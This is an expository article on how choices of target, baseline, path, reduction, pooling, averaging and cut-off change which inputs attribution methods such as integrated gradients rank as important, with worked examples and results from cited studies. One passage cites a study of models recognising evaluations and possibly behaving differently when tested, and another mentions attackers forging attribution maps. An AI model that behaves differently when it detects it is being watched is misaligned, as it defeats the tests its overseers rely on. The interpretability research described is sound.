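# How analysts' choices in aggregating attribution scores change interpretability conclusions

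## What attribution scores are and where the analyst chooses

An attribution score is a numerical estimate of how much one part of a neural network's input, or one component inside the network, contributed to a chosen output. Researchers compute these scores to find out which words led a classifier to flag a message, or which parts of a language model carry out a task. Papers rarely report the raw scores. Many methods return hundreds of values for every word, and an analyst has to reduce, pool, average and threshold them before concluding that the model relies on a particular word. Each of these operations can be done in several defensible ways, which can lead to different conclusions. In their paper on *Inseq*, a software library for attribution in text-generating models, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) call aggregation "a fundamental but often overlooked step".

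### From text to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are units produced by a program called a tokenizer. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer words are split into several, called subtokens. For example, the tokenizer for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A language model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers (a vector), typically hundreds or thousands of entries long.

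A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention heads copy information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token or, in a classifier, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A gradient is the list of slopes of an output with respect to its inputs, such as how fast a logit would change if each number in an embedding rose slightly.

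### Five ways to compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how sensitive the model output $f$ is to small changes in an input number $x_i$. Multiplying it by the input gives gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. The idea comes from linear models, where coefficient times value is exactly what a variable adds to the total. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how both scores can fail, using the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat after $x = 1$, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero and both scores give $x$ no credit. The paper proposes integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a path from a baseline to the input instead of taking the slope at one point.

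Removal, also known as occlusion, needs no gradients. The analyst replaces one part of the input with a baseline that stands for "nothing there" and records the drop in output, $f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } i)$. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* that this method may not capture interactions between parts, because it removes them one at a time. For example, if either of two words is enough to trigger a label, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

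Attention weights require no extra computation, since the model produces them anyway. Each weight is the share of a head's attention that goes to a given token. It indicates where the head drew information from, but not whether that information affected the output.

Activation patching scores internal components instead of words. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The analyst runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again while overwriting the internal vector at one layer and one position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that vector was sufficient to carry the difference. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of a component $e$ as

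$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where $Y$ is the output measure, $x$ the original prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the altered one, and $M_e(\cdot)$ the activity of the component on that prompt. They add that several well-known methods go the other way and restore original activity inside an altered run. Components with high scores are candidates for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour.

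### One sentence and nine decisions

Suppose a company has a classifier that sorts customer messages into complaints and everything else, and an analyst wants to know whether it responds to tone or merely to subject matter. One message reads "The refund was unhelpfully slow". The tokenizer produces seven tokens, because "unhelpfully" splits into "un", "helpful" and "ly". The logits are 1.5 for complaint and −0.5 for other. (The example is hypothetical, and its embeddings have two dimensions to keep the arithmetic short.)

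The analyst first picks the target, which is the single number to explain. Here it could be the complaint logit (1.5), the gap between the two logits (2.0), the complaint probability (0.88) or the loss (0.13). *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that most earlier studies explained the top prediction score, and compares that choice with the loss. Targets can also differ within one study. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the next word's raw logit for three gradient-based methods and its probability for a removal method.

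**Baseline.** To remove "refund", the analyst can delete it or replace it with a padding token or another noun, such as "delivery". Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that keep the sentence natural. The choice is less visible in gradient times input, where multiplying by $x$ amounts to measuring from a vector of zeros.

The choice of attribution method can change the conclusion. Sarti and colleagues had a model translate 49 Turkish sentences of the form "he/she is a ...", where the Turkish pronoun has no gender. They tested whether the occupation word got a higher score for jobs with a more lopsided gender balance. The rank correlation was 0.25 with gradients and 0.22 with gradient times input, both statistically significant. With integrated gradients it was 0.09 and not significant. Sarti and colleagues published all three results, but a paper that used only one method would have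 reported either a link or no clear link, and its readers would not have seen that the result depended on the method.

**Reduction.** Suppose the analyst chooses gradient times input, which gives every token one score per embedding dimension. "Refund" has (0.6, 0.1) and "slow" has (0.9, −0.7). The three pieces of "unhelpfully" have (0.3, 0.1), (−0.2, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), and the remaining words score zero. To get one number per token, the analyst can add the entries or take the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

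**Pooling.** The analyst still has to combine the scores for the pieces of "unhelpfully" into one. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, spreads each token's score evenly over its characters and then adds up the character scores in each word, which is equivalent to summing over subtokens. In the Turkish study, Sarti and colleagues kept only the first token of a multi-token occupation. That rule, like their use of the L2 norm, is in a footnote.

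| Word | Dimensions summed, subtokens summed | L2 norm, subtokens summed | L2 norm, subtokens averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| unhelpfully | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| slow | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Plain sums rank the subject word first, ahead of both tone words. Switching to the L2 norm reverses the order, because the positive and negative entries for "slow" no longer cancel. Averaging the subtokens then moves "unhelpfully" from second place to last. All three columns use the same classifier, message and gradients.

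**Layer or component.** These scores are for the embeddings, before any layer has run. The analyst could also compute scores at a middle layer, but by then attention has mixed information across positions. The vector at "refund" also holds information from other words, so a high score there is no longer clearly a score for "refund". An analyst interested in mechanism would patch attention heads instead and report scores for heads rather than words.

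**Averaging.** One message shows little about a classifier, so analysts average scores across messages. Suppose "refund" scores 0.7 in this message and −0.5 in "Thanks for the quick refund". The mean is 0.1, which makes the word look irrelevant, although the mean of the absolute values is 0.6. Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as implicitly estimating the average effect over all relevant inputs, and they test replacing the mean with a median.

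The analyst must choose a **cut-off** for which words or sentences count as important. *More Than Words* (2021) uses the top 25% of sentences in a text; other analysts might take the top word or the top two. In the first column of the table, a top-one rule selects only "refund", but a top-two rule also selects "unhelpfully", which undermines the claim that tone plays no part.

The analyst also chooses how broadly to state the result in the paper. The narrow claim that "refund" had the largest summed score for the complaint logit in this message is true by construction. Readers will remember the broader claim that the classifier relies on subject matter and ignores tone, but the L2 columns are evidence against it.

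A specification is a complete set of choices, from target to claim. With two options at each of the nine steps there are $2^9 = 512$ specifications, and with three options there are $3^9 = 19{,}683$. Some combinations make no sense. Removal returns a single number, so it needs no reduction, and gradient times input has its baseline fixed at zero. If those are the two methods under consideration, only 256 of the 512 specifications remain. Many of these will lead to the same conclusion, and a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible specification, measures how many do.

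### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists called this kind of latitude "researcher degrees of freedom" well before anyone applied the term to language models. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used it in *False-Positive Psychology* for the decisions that researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more observations, which ones to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. In roughly 30 articles on reaction times, they found cut-offs for a "too fast" response that included 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. None of these is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

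"False-Positive Psychology" demonstrates the danger of flexible analysis with a real experiment that produced an absurd result. People who had heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than people who had heard another song (p = 0.040). The effect depended on adjusting for the age of each participant's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33. In simulated data containing no effect, testing two outcome measures instead of one raised the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to 9.5%, and combining four common kinds of flexibility raised it to 61%.

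Simmons and colleagues attribute the behaviour to ambiguity about the right choice together with a wish to find something, and explicitly not to malice. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, add that a researcher can run a single analysis, in good faith, and still have the problem. They distinguish a test chosen in advance from a test whose details depend on the data, even if the researcher never tries a second one. They distinguish both from fishing, which is trying many tests and reporting the best. In the refund example, an analyst might look at the raw vectors, notice the mixed signs for "slow", and reasonably choose the L2 norm to stop them cancelling. With other vectors the same analyst would have taken the sum, just as reasonably, so the published ranking depends on that choice whether or not anyone computed the alternative.

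The mechanism behind the 61% figure also applies to attribution, though the figure itself does not, since many attribution claims involve no significance test. Attribution may be more exposed to the mechanism in one respect. There is usually no independent record of what the model actually used, so an analyst can easily take a plausible ranking as a sign that the settings were right.

The best general estimate of how often defensible analytical choices change a conclusion comes from outside machine learning. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports 504 independent reanalyses of 100 published studies, each using the original data. Analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, a null or inconclusive result in 24%, and a result in the opposite direction in 2%. Although most reanalyses confirmed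 the original conclusion, only 34 of the 100 claims were confirmed by every analyst who tested them.

### Sampling noise, random seeds and manipulation

Two attribution results can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the analyst's settings.

Sampling noise comes from having a limited set of examples. Méloux and colleagues measure it by drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original one, with replacement, and rerunning the whole procedure on each. They measure sensitivity to method separately, by holding the data fixed and changing the settings. More data reduces only sampling noise. If half of all messages give "refund" a score of 0.7 and half give it −0.5, a million messages will produce very precise estimates of the mean and the mean absolute value, but the first will still be 0.1 and the second 0.6.

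Differences in analysts' choices can produce about as much variation in results as sampling error. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams the same financial data and hypotheses. On whether market efficiency had changed over time, the middle half of the teams' estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. A typical team's sampling error would have produced a spread of about 3.4 percentage points.

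The analyst chooses the prompt wording, but part of the difference this choice makes is real, because the model does different things with different phrasings. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish between how a circuit changes when researchers draw a new batch from the same distribution and how it changes when they rephrase the prompts. They find that different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model.

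Changing the random seed changes the model itself. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 text classifiers per task that differed only in the seed, which sets the order of the training data, the units switched off during training and the starting weights of the output layer. They compared word scores across models of equal accuracy. The scores agreed almost perfectly when the task was to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James". When only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any two-class model, one can construct another that gives every input the same label but has arbitrarily different gradients nearly everywhere. Disagreement between models' scores is therefore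 not necessarily an error in the analysis, because the models may work differently and each set of scores may be right about its own model.

How unstable models look across random seeds depends partly on the unit the analyst chooses to score. *More Than Words* compared two film-review classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. The top-scoring quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of cases, and sentences were more stable than single tokens across the paper's tests.

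*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, cites work showing that an attacker can produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction. Such an attacker deliberately tampers with what is under study, whereas an analyst who prefers the L2 norm to the sum leaves it unchanged and can disclose the choice in half a line. Simmons and colleagues designed their disclosure rules for honest researchers like this analyst, and concede that the rules will not help against willful deception.

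## Baselines and the output being explained

An analyst chooses the baseline and the output to explain before computing any scores, and either choice can change which word or pixel scores highest. Integrated gradients is a good method for seeing why, because its formula includes the baseline.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Let $x$ be the input, $x'$ the baseline and $f$ the target. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line between the two:

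$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the line is at the baseline, and at $\alpha = 1$ it reaches the input. Along the way each coordinate $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $f(x) - f(x')$. Each term on the right becomes the score of one coordinate:

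$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores therefore add up exactly to the difference in output between input and baseline, a property called completeness. For the function from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, with input 2 and baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in output, whereas the plain gradient gave zero.

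In practice, software averages the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in output, and adding points if they disagree. This check can reveal that the approximation is too coarse, but not that the baseline is bad, because completeness holds for every baseline.

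### One function, three rankings

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 2 at the input (2, 1). Its slope is $x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_1$ with respect to $x_2$.

From the baseline (0, 0), the path is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The score of $x_1$ is $2\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1$, and the score of $x_2$ is $1\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 1$. From (0, 1), only $x_1$ changes, with a constant slope of 1, so $x_1$ scores 2 and $x_2$ scores 0. From (2, 0), only $x_2$ changes, with a constant slope of 2, so $x_2$ scores 2 and $x_1$ scores 0.

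| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three baselines satisfy completeness and follow the original advice to pick a baseline with an output near zero. Yet $x_1$ and $x_2$ tie under one baseline, $x_1$ ranks higher under another, and $x_2$ ranks higher under the third.

Sundararajan and colleagues also ask that the baseline carry no signal. Their reason is that someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly until it scores zero for "elephant", and attributions computed with that picture as the baseline would reflect its quirks. This condition favours (0, 0), but only if zero means "absent" for both variables. If $x_2$ is a temperature in Celsius, zero still carries signal because it means a cold temperature. The formula doesn't include what the numbers stand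 for, so the analyst has to supply that information.

After fixing the baseline, an analyst must still choose a path from it to the input. Starting from (0, 0), raising $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second gives the scores (0, 2), and the opposite order gives (2, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike. Averaging over all the orders, as Shapley values do, also treats them alike but can give different scores. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the average over orders splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

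### What each baseline asks

Each of the common baselines compares the input with something different.

| Baseline | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector or black image | What does this input add to all-zero numbers? | Zero may not mean "absent" |
| Padding token | What do these words add to filler of the same length? | The model may never have learned to read filler as missing text |
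| Mask or unknown token | What do these words add to hidden or unrecognised ones? | Only some models train on masks |
| Mean | Why does the output differ from that for an average input? | The average may resemble no real input |
| Blurred copy | What do sharp details add to coarse shapes and colours? | The coarse shapes themselves get little credit |
| Expected baseline | How does this input differ from typical examples, averaged over many? | Averaging can hide disagreement |

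*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) builds the zero, mask, padding and mean baselines for RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The paper leaves the special tokens at the start and end of the text unchanged, so they score zero. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, uses the embedding of a single space as its baseline. Sarpong and Commey add baselines tailored to the data, such as a paraphrase of a sentence.

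An expected baseline averages the scores computed against many examples from the training data. Averaging can hide the results from individual baselines, even though it seems to avoid the need to choose one. In the product example, an equal average over the three baselines gives (1, 1), a tie, although two of the three produce a clear winner.

A sequential variant of integrated gradients masks one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence in place. In the product example, the baseline is (0, 1) when scoring $x_1$ and (2, 0) when scoring $x_2$. Each scores 2, so the total is 4, twice the output. This is expected because each score measures how much the output would drop if only that word were masked. By completeness, the sum of a word's scores over its embedding dimensions equals its score under the removal method with a mask as the replacement.

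### Dark pixels and unnatural paths

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ makes the score zero for any pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline, however much the model depends on that pixel. If a classifier recognises crows by their black feathers, a black baseline gives the completely black pixels in those feathers a score of zero. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels, such as those in a swan's feathers.

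Gradient times input has the same blind spot, but it is easier to miss because the method has no baseline setting. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) show in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that data preparation can also change what the method's implicit baseline of zero represents. Many analysts standardise their inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then represents the average, so the scores explain a departure from average conditions, even though the attribution method is unchanged.

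Paths cause a separate problem. A photograph dimmed by half still looks like a photograph, but half of a word's embedding corresponds to no word. Gradients at such points may reflect behaviour that the model never shows on real text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that autoregressive models, which generate text one token after another, have no trained baseline because they never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information. The paper's own diffusion language model learns by filling in masked tokens, so its mask has a learned meaning and both ends of the path appear in training. The argument is weaker for the points in between, because they blend a mask with a word and masked text contains only one or the other.

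Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in film-review sentences and counted how often Gemma-2b, a small autoregressive model, assigned the result a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. With the instruction-tuned version, 97% to 100% of sentences fell below that threshold when the replacements were unknown tokens, and 93% to 99% did when they were masks. With a version fine-tuned on the classification task, no replacement put more than 2.3% of sentences below the threshold. A baseline that seems harmless on a fine-tuned classifier may therefore produce text that is very unlikely under a general-purpose model.

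### Comparisons on images

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, compared three baselines on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the classifier ResNet18. They scored the results with DiffID, which is the score on an insertion test minus the score on a deletion test. The insertion test adds pixels in order of attributed importance, and the deletion test removes them in that order. A higher DiffID is better, because a good ranking makes the model's confidence rise early during insertion and fall early during deletion.

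| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Guided integrated gradients bends the path to avoid steep gradients. The spectral version, which the paper introduces, adds the image's dominant structure before its fine detail. Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred one nearly doubles the score for ordinary integrated gradients, but the guided method does best with a mean baseline and the spectral method with a zero baseline.

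The ranking of the methods also changes with the baseline. The spectral method ranks first with zero and blur, while the guided method ranks first with the mean and last with blur. Kim and colleagues use zero for all three methods in their main comparison. In the table above, the spectral method beats ordinary integrated gradients by 0.189 with zero but by only 0.010 with blur. A reader's view of how much the new path helps would therefore depend heavily on which baseline the paper featured.

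These figures come from one network, and DiffID measures only how well a ranking predicts changes in confidence, not whether the baseline suits the analyst's question. A blurred baseline keeps most of an image's colour, so it is unsuitable for testing whether a classifier relies on overall colour, regardless of its DiffID score.

### The 2025 guidelines

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) propose a general rule for classifiers. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the model assigns both classes equal probability. It should be the boundary point closest to the input and lie within the range of the training data. The path from a distant baseline to the input can cross the boundary several times, which mixes gradients from unrelated parts of the model.

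Morasso and colleagues' search algorithm starts from an example and steps towards a randomly chosen example of the opposite class. It takes larger steps when the model is more confident and stops when the probability reaches 0.5. They tested it on artificial data with two or three features and on simulated brain images with 5,290 features, 53 of them informative. Nearby boundary points gave only positive scores, while distant or random baselines gave both positive and negative scores.

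In simple cases, geometry guarantees the all-positive scores that Morasso and colleagues treat as a sign of reliability. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, the shortest route from the boundary to the input runs parallel to the weights. Each feature's displacement and gradient are then both proportional to $w_i$, so its score is proportional to $w_i^2$, which is never negative. The features also rank the same for every input, so the scores describe the classifier as a whole rather than the particular example. They cannot show an analyst which features counted against a decision.

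The paper acknowledges that it tested only integrated gradients and synthetic data. Extending the rule to text generation would require further choices, because a language model picks among thousands of tokens and has no single boundary between two classes.

The rule appears to contradict the older advice, because the probability on the boundary is 0.5, which is not near zero. The two agree if the output being explained is the difference between the two logits, which is exactly zero on the boundary, so whether a baseline is "neutral" depends on the output being explained.

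### Tests on generative language models

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares attribution methods on models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. The test replaces the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and records the change in the log-probability of the correct next word, so a more negative score is better. When padding replaced the tokens in passages where the model must predict the last word, integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored −0.77 on LLaMA-3.2 3B, compared with −1.32 for gradient times input and −0.34 for random choice. Integrated gradients and gradient times input scored almost the same on Qwen2.5 3B, at −1.80 and −1.81, and both scored −0.51 on Gemma-3 4B.

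Gradient times input also uses a zero baseline, so the gap on LLaMA probably comes more from the path than from the baseline itself. The paper suggests that the gap arises because, near the zero end of the path, some tokens become attention sinks, which absorb attention regardless of their content.

The results also depend on what the test replaces tokens with. On a translation task with LLaMA-3.2 1B, integrated gradients was the strongest of the established methods when tokens were replaced with zeros, but gradient times input did better than integrated gradients when they were replaced with padding (−1.46 versus −1.27).

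Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had a second model rewrite the highest-scoring words in a film review until Gemma-2b changed its classification. With one of their rewriting models, changing the fine-tuned classifier's output required masking an average of 33.5% of tokens when they were selected by gradient size, 44.6% when selected at random, and 45.7% when selected by integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients could have done no better than random selection because the integral was approximated too coarsely, with only five points on the path rather than the recommended 20 to 300.

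*GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to choose tokens for steering a model's behaviour, reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested, on both language models and models that also process images. The three studies differ in their models, tests and purposes, so I would not treat their disagreement as evidence for or against any one baseline.

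### Choosing the target

Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Sarpong and Commey define attribution for a logit. Attributions for these two outputs can rank words differently, because a word can raise several logits at once.

Take the summed scores of "refund", "unhelpfully" and "slow" for the complaint logit in the previous section. Suppose the same words' scores for the other logit are 0.60, −0.10 and −0.30. Subtracting gives the scores for the gap between the logits:

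| Word | Complaint logit | Other logit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| unhelpfully | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| slow | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.50 |

The word "refund" contributes most to the complaint logit but least to the model's choice of "complaint" over "other". Both results are true of the same model, but only the contribution to the choice explains its decision.

With two classes, the probability and the loss are both functions of the gap. If $g$ is the gap and $p$ the complaint probability, then

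$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial x_i} = -(1-p)\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}$$

At a single input, $p$ is the same for every word, so gradient times input ranks words identically for the logit gap and the probability. The ranking is reversed for the loss, because a word that supports the correct class lowers the loss. Integrated gradients doesn't guarantee these relationships, because $p$ changes along the path. The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so a probability target gives the most weight to the part of the path where $p$ is near 0.5.

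Kim and colleagues compared explaining the logit with explaining the probability, using their spectral method. Using the logit lowered DiffID in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by an average of 0.129 from a mean of 0.405. The ranking of methods stayed the same. However, DiffID tracks the model's confidence, so it may favour the probability, which also tracks confidence.

For text generation, an analyst can explain why a model predicts one token, or why it predicts that token rather than another. An explanation of "Paris" alone credits every word that makes a city likely, including words that support "Rome" just as much. Contrasting "Paris" with "Rome" cancels that shared support. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use contrasts throughout, with the second most likely label as the alternative.

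When subtracting the alternative token's integrated gradients scores from the chosen token's, some analysts first divide each set of scores by its L2 norm. This can change which word ranks higher. Suppose two words score 4 and 2 for the chosen token, and 1 and 0 for the alternative. Plain subtraction gives 3 and 2, so the first word ranks higher. Dividing by the norms first gives −0.11 and 0.45, so the second word does. The rescaled scores also no longer add up to a difference in output.

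### Does an explicit baseline state the question?

Some researchers consider dependence on the baseline useful. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a geoscience paper, argues that attribution is ill-defined without a baseline, even for very simple models. Higgs and colleagues conclude that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes the analyst's question clear.

A network that predicts the global mean temperature from a map of temperatures for 2022 is a good example of how the baseline changes attribution scores. With a baseline of 0°C, the scores highlight the tropics and subtropics, which receive the most sunlight. With the average for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they highlight land and mid-latitude oceans, where warming since then has contributed most to the prediction. With 2025 as the baseline, which is only 0.3°C warmer, all the scores are small. These maps do not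 conflict, because each explains how the prediction differs from the one the network would make for that baseline.

Higgs and colleagues support this with experiments on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic weather. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agreed closely when both used the mean state as the baseline. Plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with the methods that have a built-in zero baseline, with signed correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Much of the apparent disagreement between methods may therefore be a difference in what they measure.

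I think the argument works when the baseline has a meaning outside the formula, as pre-industrial temperatures do, but less well when the baseline is a zero embedding. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses integrated gradients to find which words lead Phi-3 models to label a text "Evaluation" rather than "Deployment". This matters because a model that recognises a test might behave differently in it. The target, the difference between the two logits, is easy to put into words, but the baseline is a set of zero vectors that no text produces. The paper also discards the scores for the instructions surrounding the text, so the remaining scores need not add up to the full difference in output. If the baseline kept the instructions and swapped in a neutral text, a reader could state the question being answered: what in this text, compared with the neutral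 one, points to an evaluation?

A meaningful baseline fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how that sum is divided among tokens. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a fully masked prompt as its baseline, so its scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. Anyone can check this total by running the model twice, once with the prompt and once with it masked. Each token's share also depends on the path, just as different routes from (0, 0) divided the same output of 2 differently between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Claims about which word mattered most rely on these shares, so they depend on the path too.

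## Turning a vector of scores into one number per token

A gradient has one slope for each number in a token's embedding, so gradient methods give each token 768 scores in a model with 768-dimensional embeddings. Individual scores rarely mean anything to a reader, so the analyst uses a reduction to combine them into one number.

### Four reductions, three tokens

For a token with scores $s_1, \dots, s_d$, the common reductions are

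$$\text{sum} = \sum_k s_k, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k s_k, \qquad L_1 = \sum_k |s_k|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

Applied to three tokens with four dimensions each, they give:

| Token | Scores | Sum | Mean | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 6.5 | 4.27 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

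The sum ranks the tokens C, B, A. The L1 norm ranks them C, A, B, and the L2 norm ranks them A, C, B. Token A moves from last place to first although the model, the input and the attribution method stay the same. The mean always gives the same ranking as the sum, because it divides every token's sum by the same $d$.

A comes last under the sum because its 3 and −3 cancel. The L1 norm drops the signs before adding, which puts A above B. The L2 norm also drops the signs, but squaring gives extra weight to large entries, which favors A's two concentrated scores over C's evenly spread ones. For a vector with $d$ entries, the L2 norm lies between $L_1/\sqrt{d}$, when all entries are the same size, and $L_1$, when only one entry is non-zero. With 768 dimensions, two tokens with the same L1 norm can differ almost 28-fold in L2.

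Norms also hide whether a token raises or lowers the output. A token D with scores (−2, −2, −2, −2) lowers the output as strongly as C raises it. D's sum is −8, but its L1 and L2 norms are the same as C's. An analyst who wants the strongest evidence in either direction can take the absolute value after summing, which gives C and D a score of 8 and A a score of 0.5. The L1 norm takes absolute values before summing, so it gives A a score of 6.5.

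Only the sum keeps completeness without rescaling. Suppose A, B and C make up the whole input and their scores come from integrated gradients. The twelve scores add up to 10.5, the difference in output between the input and the baseline, and so do the three sums. The means add up to 2.625, which the analyst can correct by multiplying by 4. The L1 norms add up to 16.5 and the L2 norms to 9.27, and no fixed multiplier turns either into the change in output. Saying that a word "accounts for 40% of the prediction" therefore makes sense only with sums or rescaled means. Gradient times input does not generally satisfy completeness, so there is generally no completeness to lose by taking a norm of its scores.

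### Explanations across translations

Zaman and Belinkov's *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) measured how much the reduction matters. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, on English sentence pairs to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds for each model.

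Zaman and Belinkov's test assumes that a faithful method should explain similar inputs in similar ways. To a multilingual model, a sentence and its translation are similar inputs, and both are natural text, unlike a sentence with words deleted. They scored every word in each English sentence and in its Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. They then matched the words with an alignment program and added up the scores of the translated words matched to each English word. For "8pm", for example, they added the scores of German "20" and "Uhr". They compared the English scores with these sums using the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, and averaged it over sentences and languages.

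| Method | Mean | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.059 | 0.720 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.188 | 0.610 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.003 | 0.566 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| Layer activation | 0.555 | 0.697 |

Gradient times input is close to the worst method in the study when its scores are aggregated with the mean, and the best when they are aggregated with the L2 norm. The choice of target mattered far less than the choice of aggregation. Explaining the loss instead of the top prediction score changed the mean and L2 results only to 0.076 and 0.721, respectively.

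The absolute gradient shows that the gap comes from the signs. This method discards signs before the reduction, so its mean is the L1 norm divided by $d$, and it scores almost the same as L2. Guided backpropagation keeps the signs and alters gradients only where they pass through units called ReLUs, which these models do not use in their main layers. Its L2 results match those of the absolute gradient in every test, so the two methods were probably reducing the same gradients. Yet the mean scored 0.003 for guided backpropagation and 0.568 for the absolute gradient.

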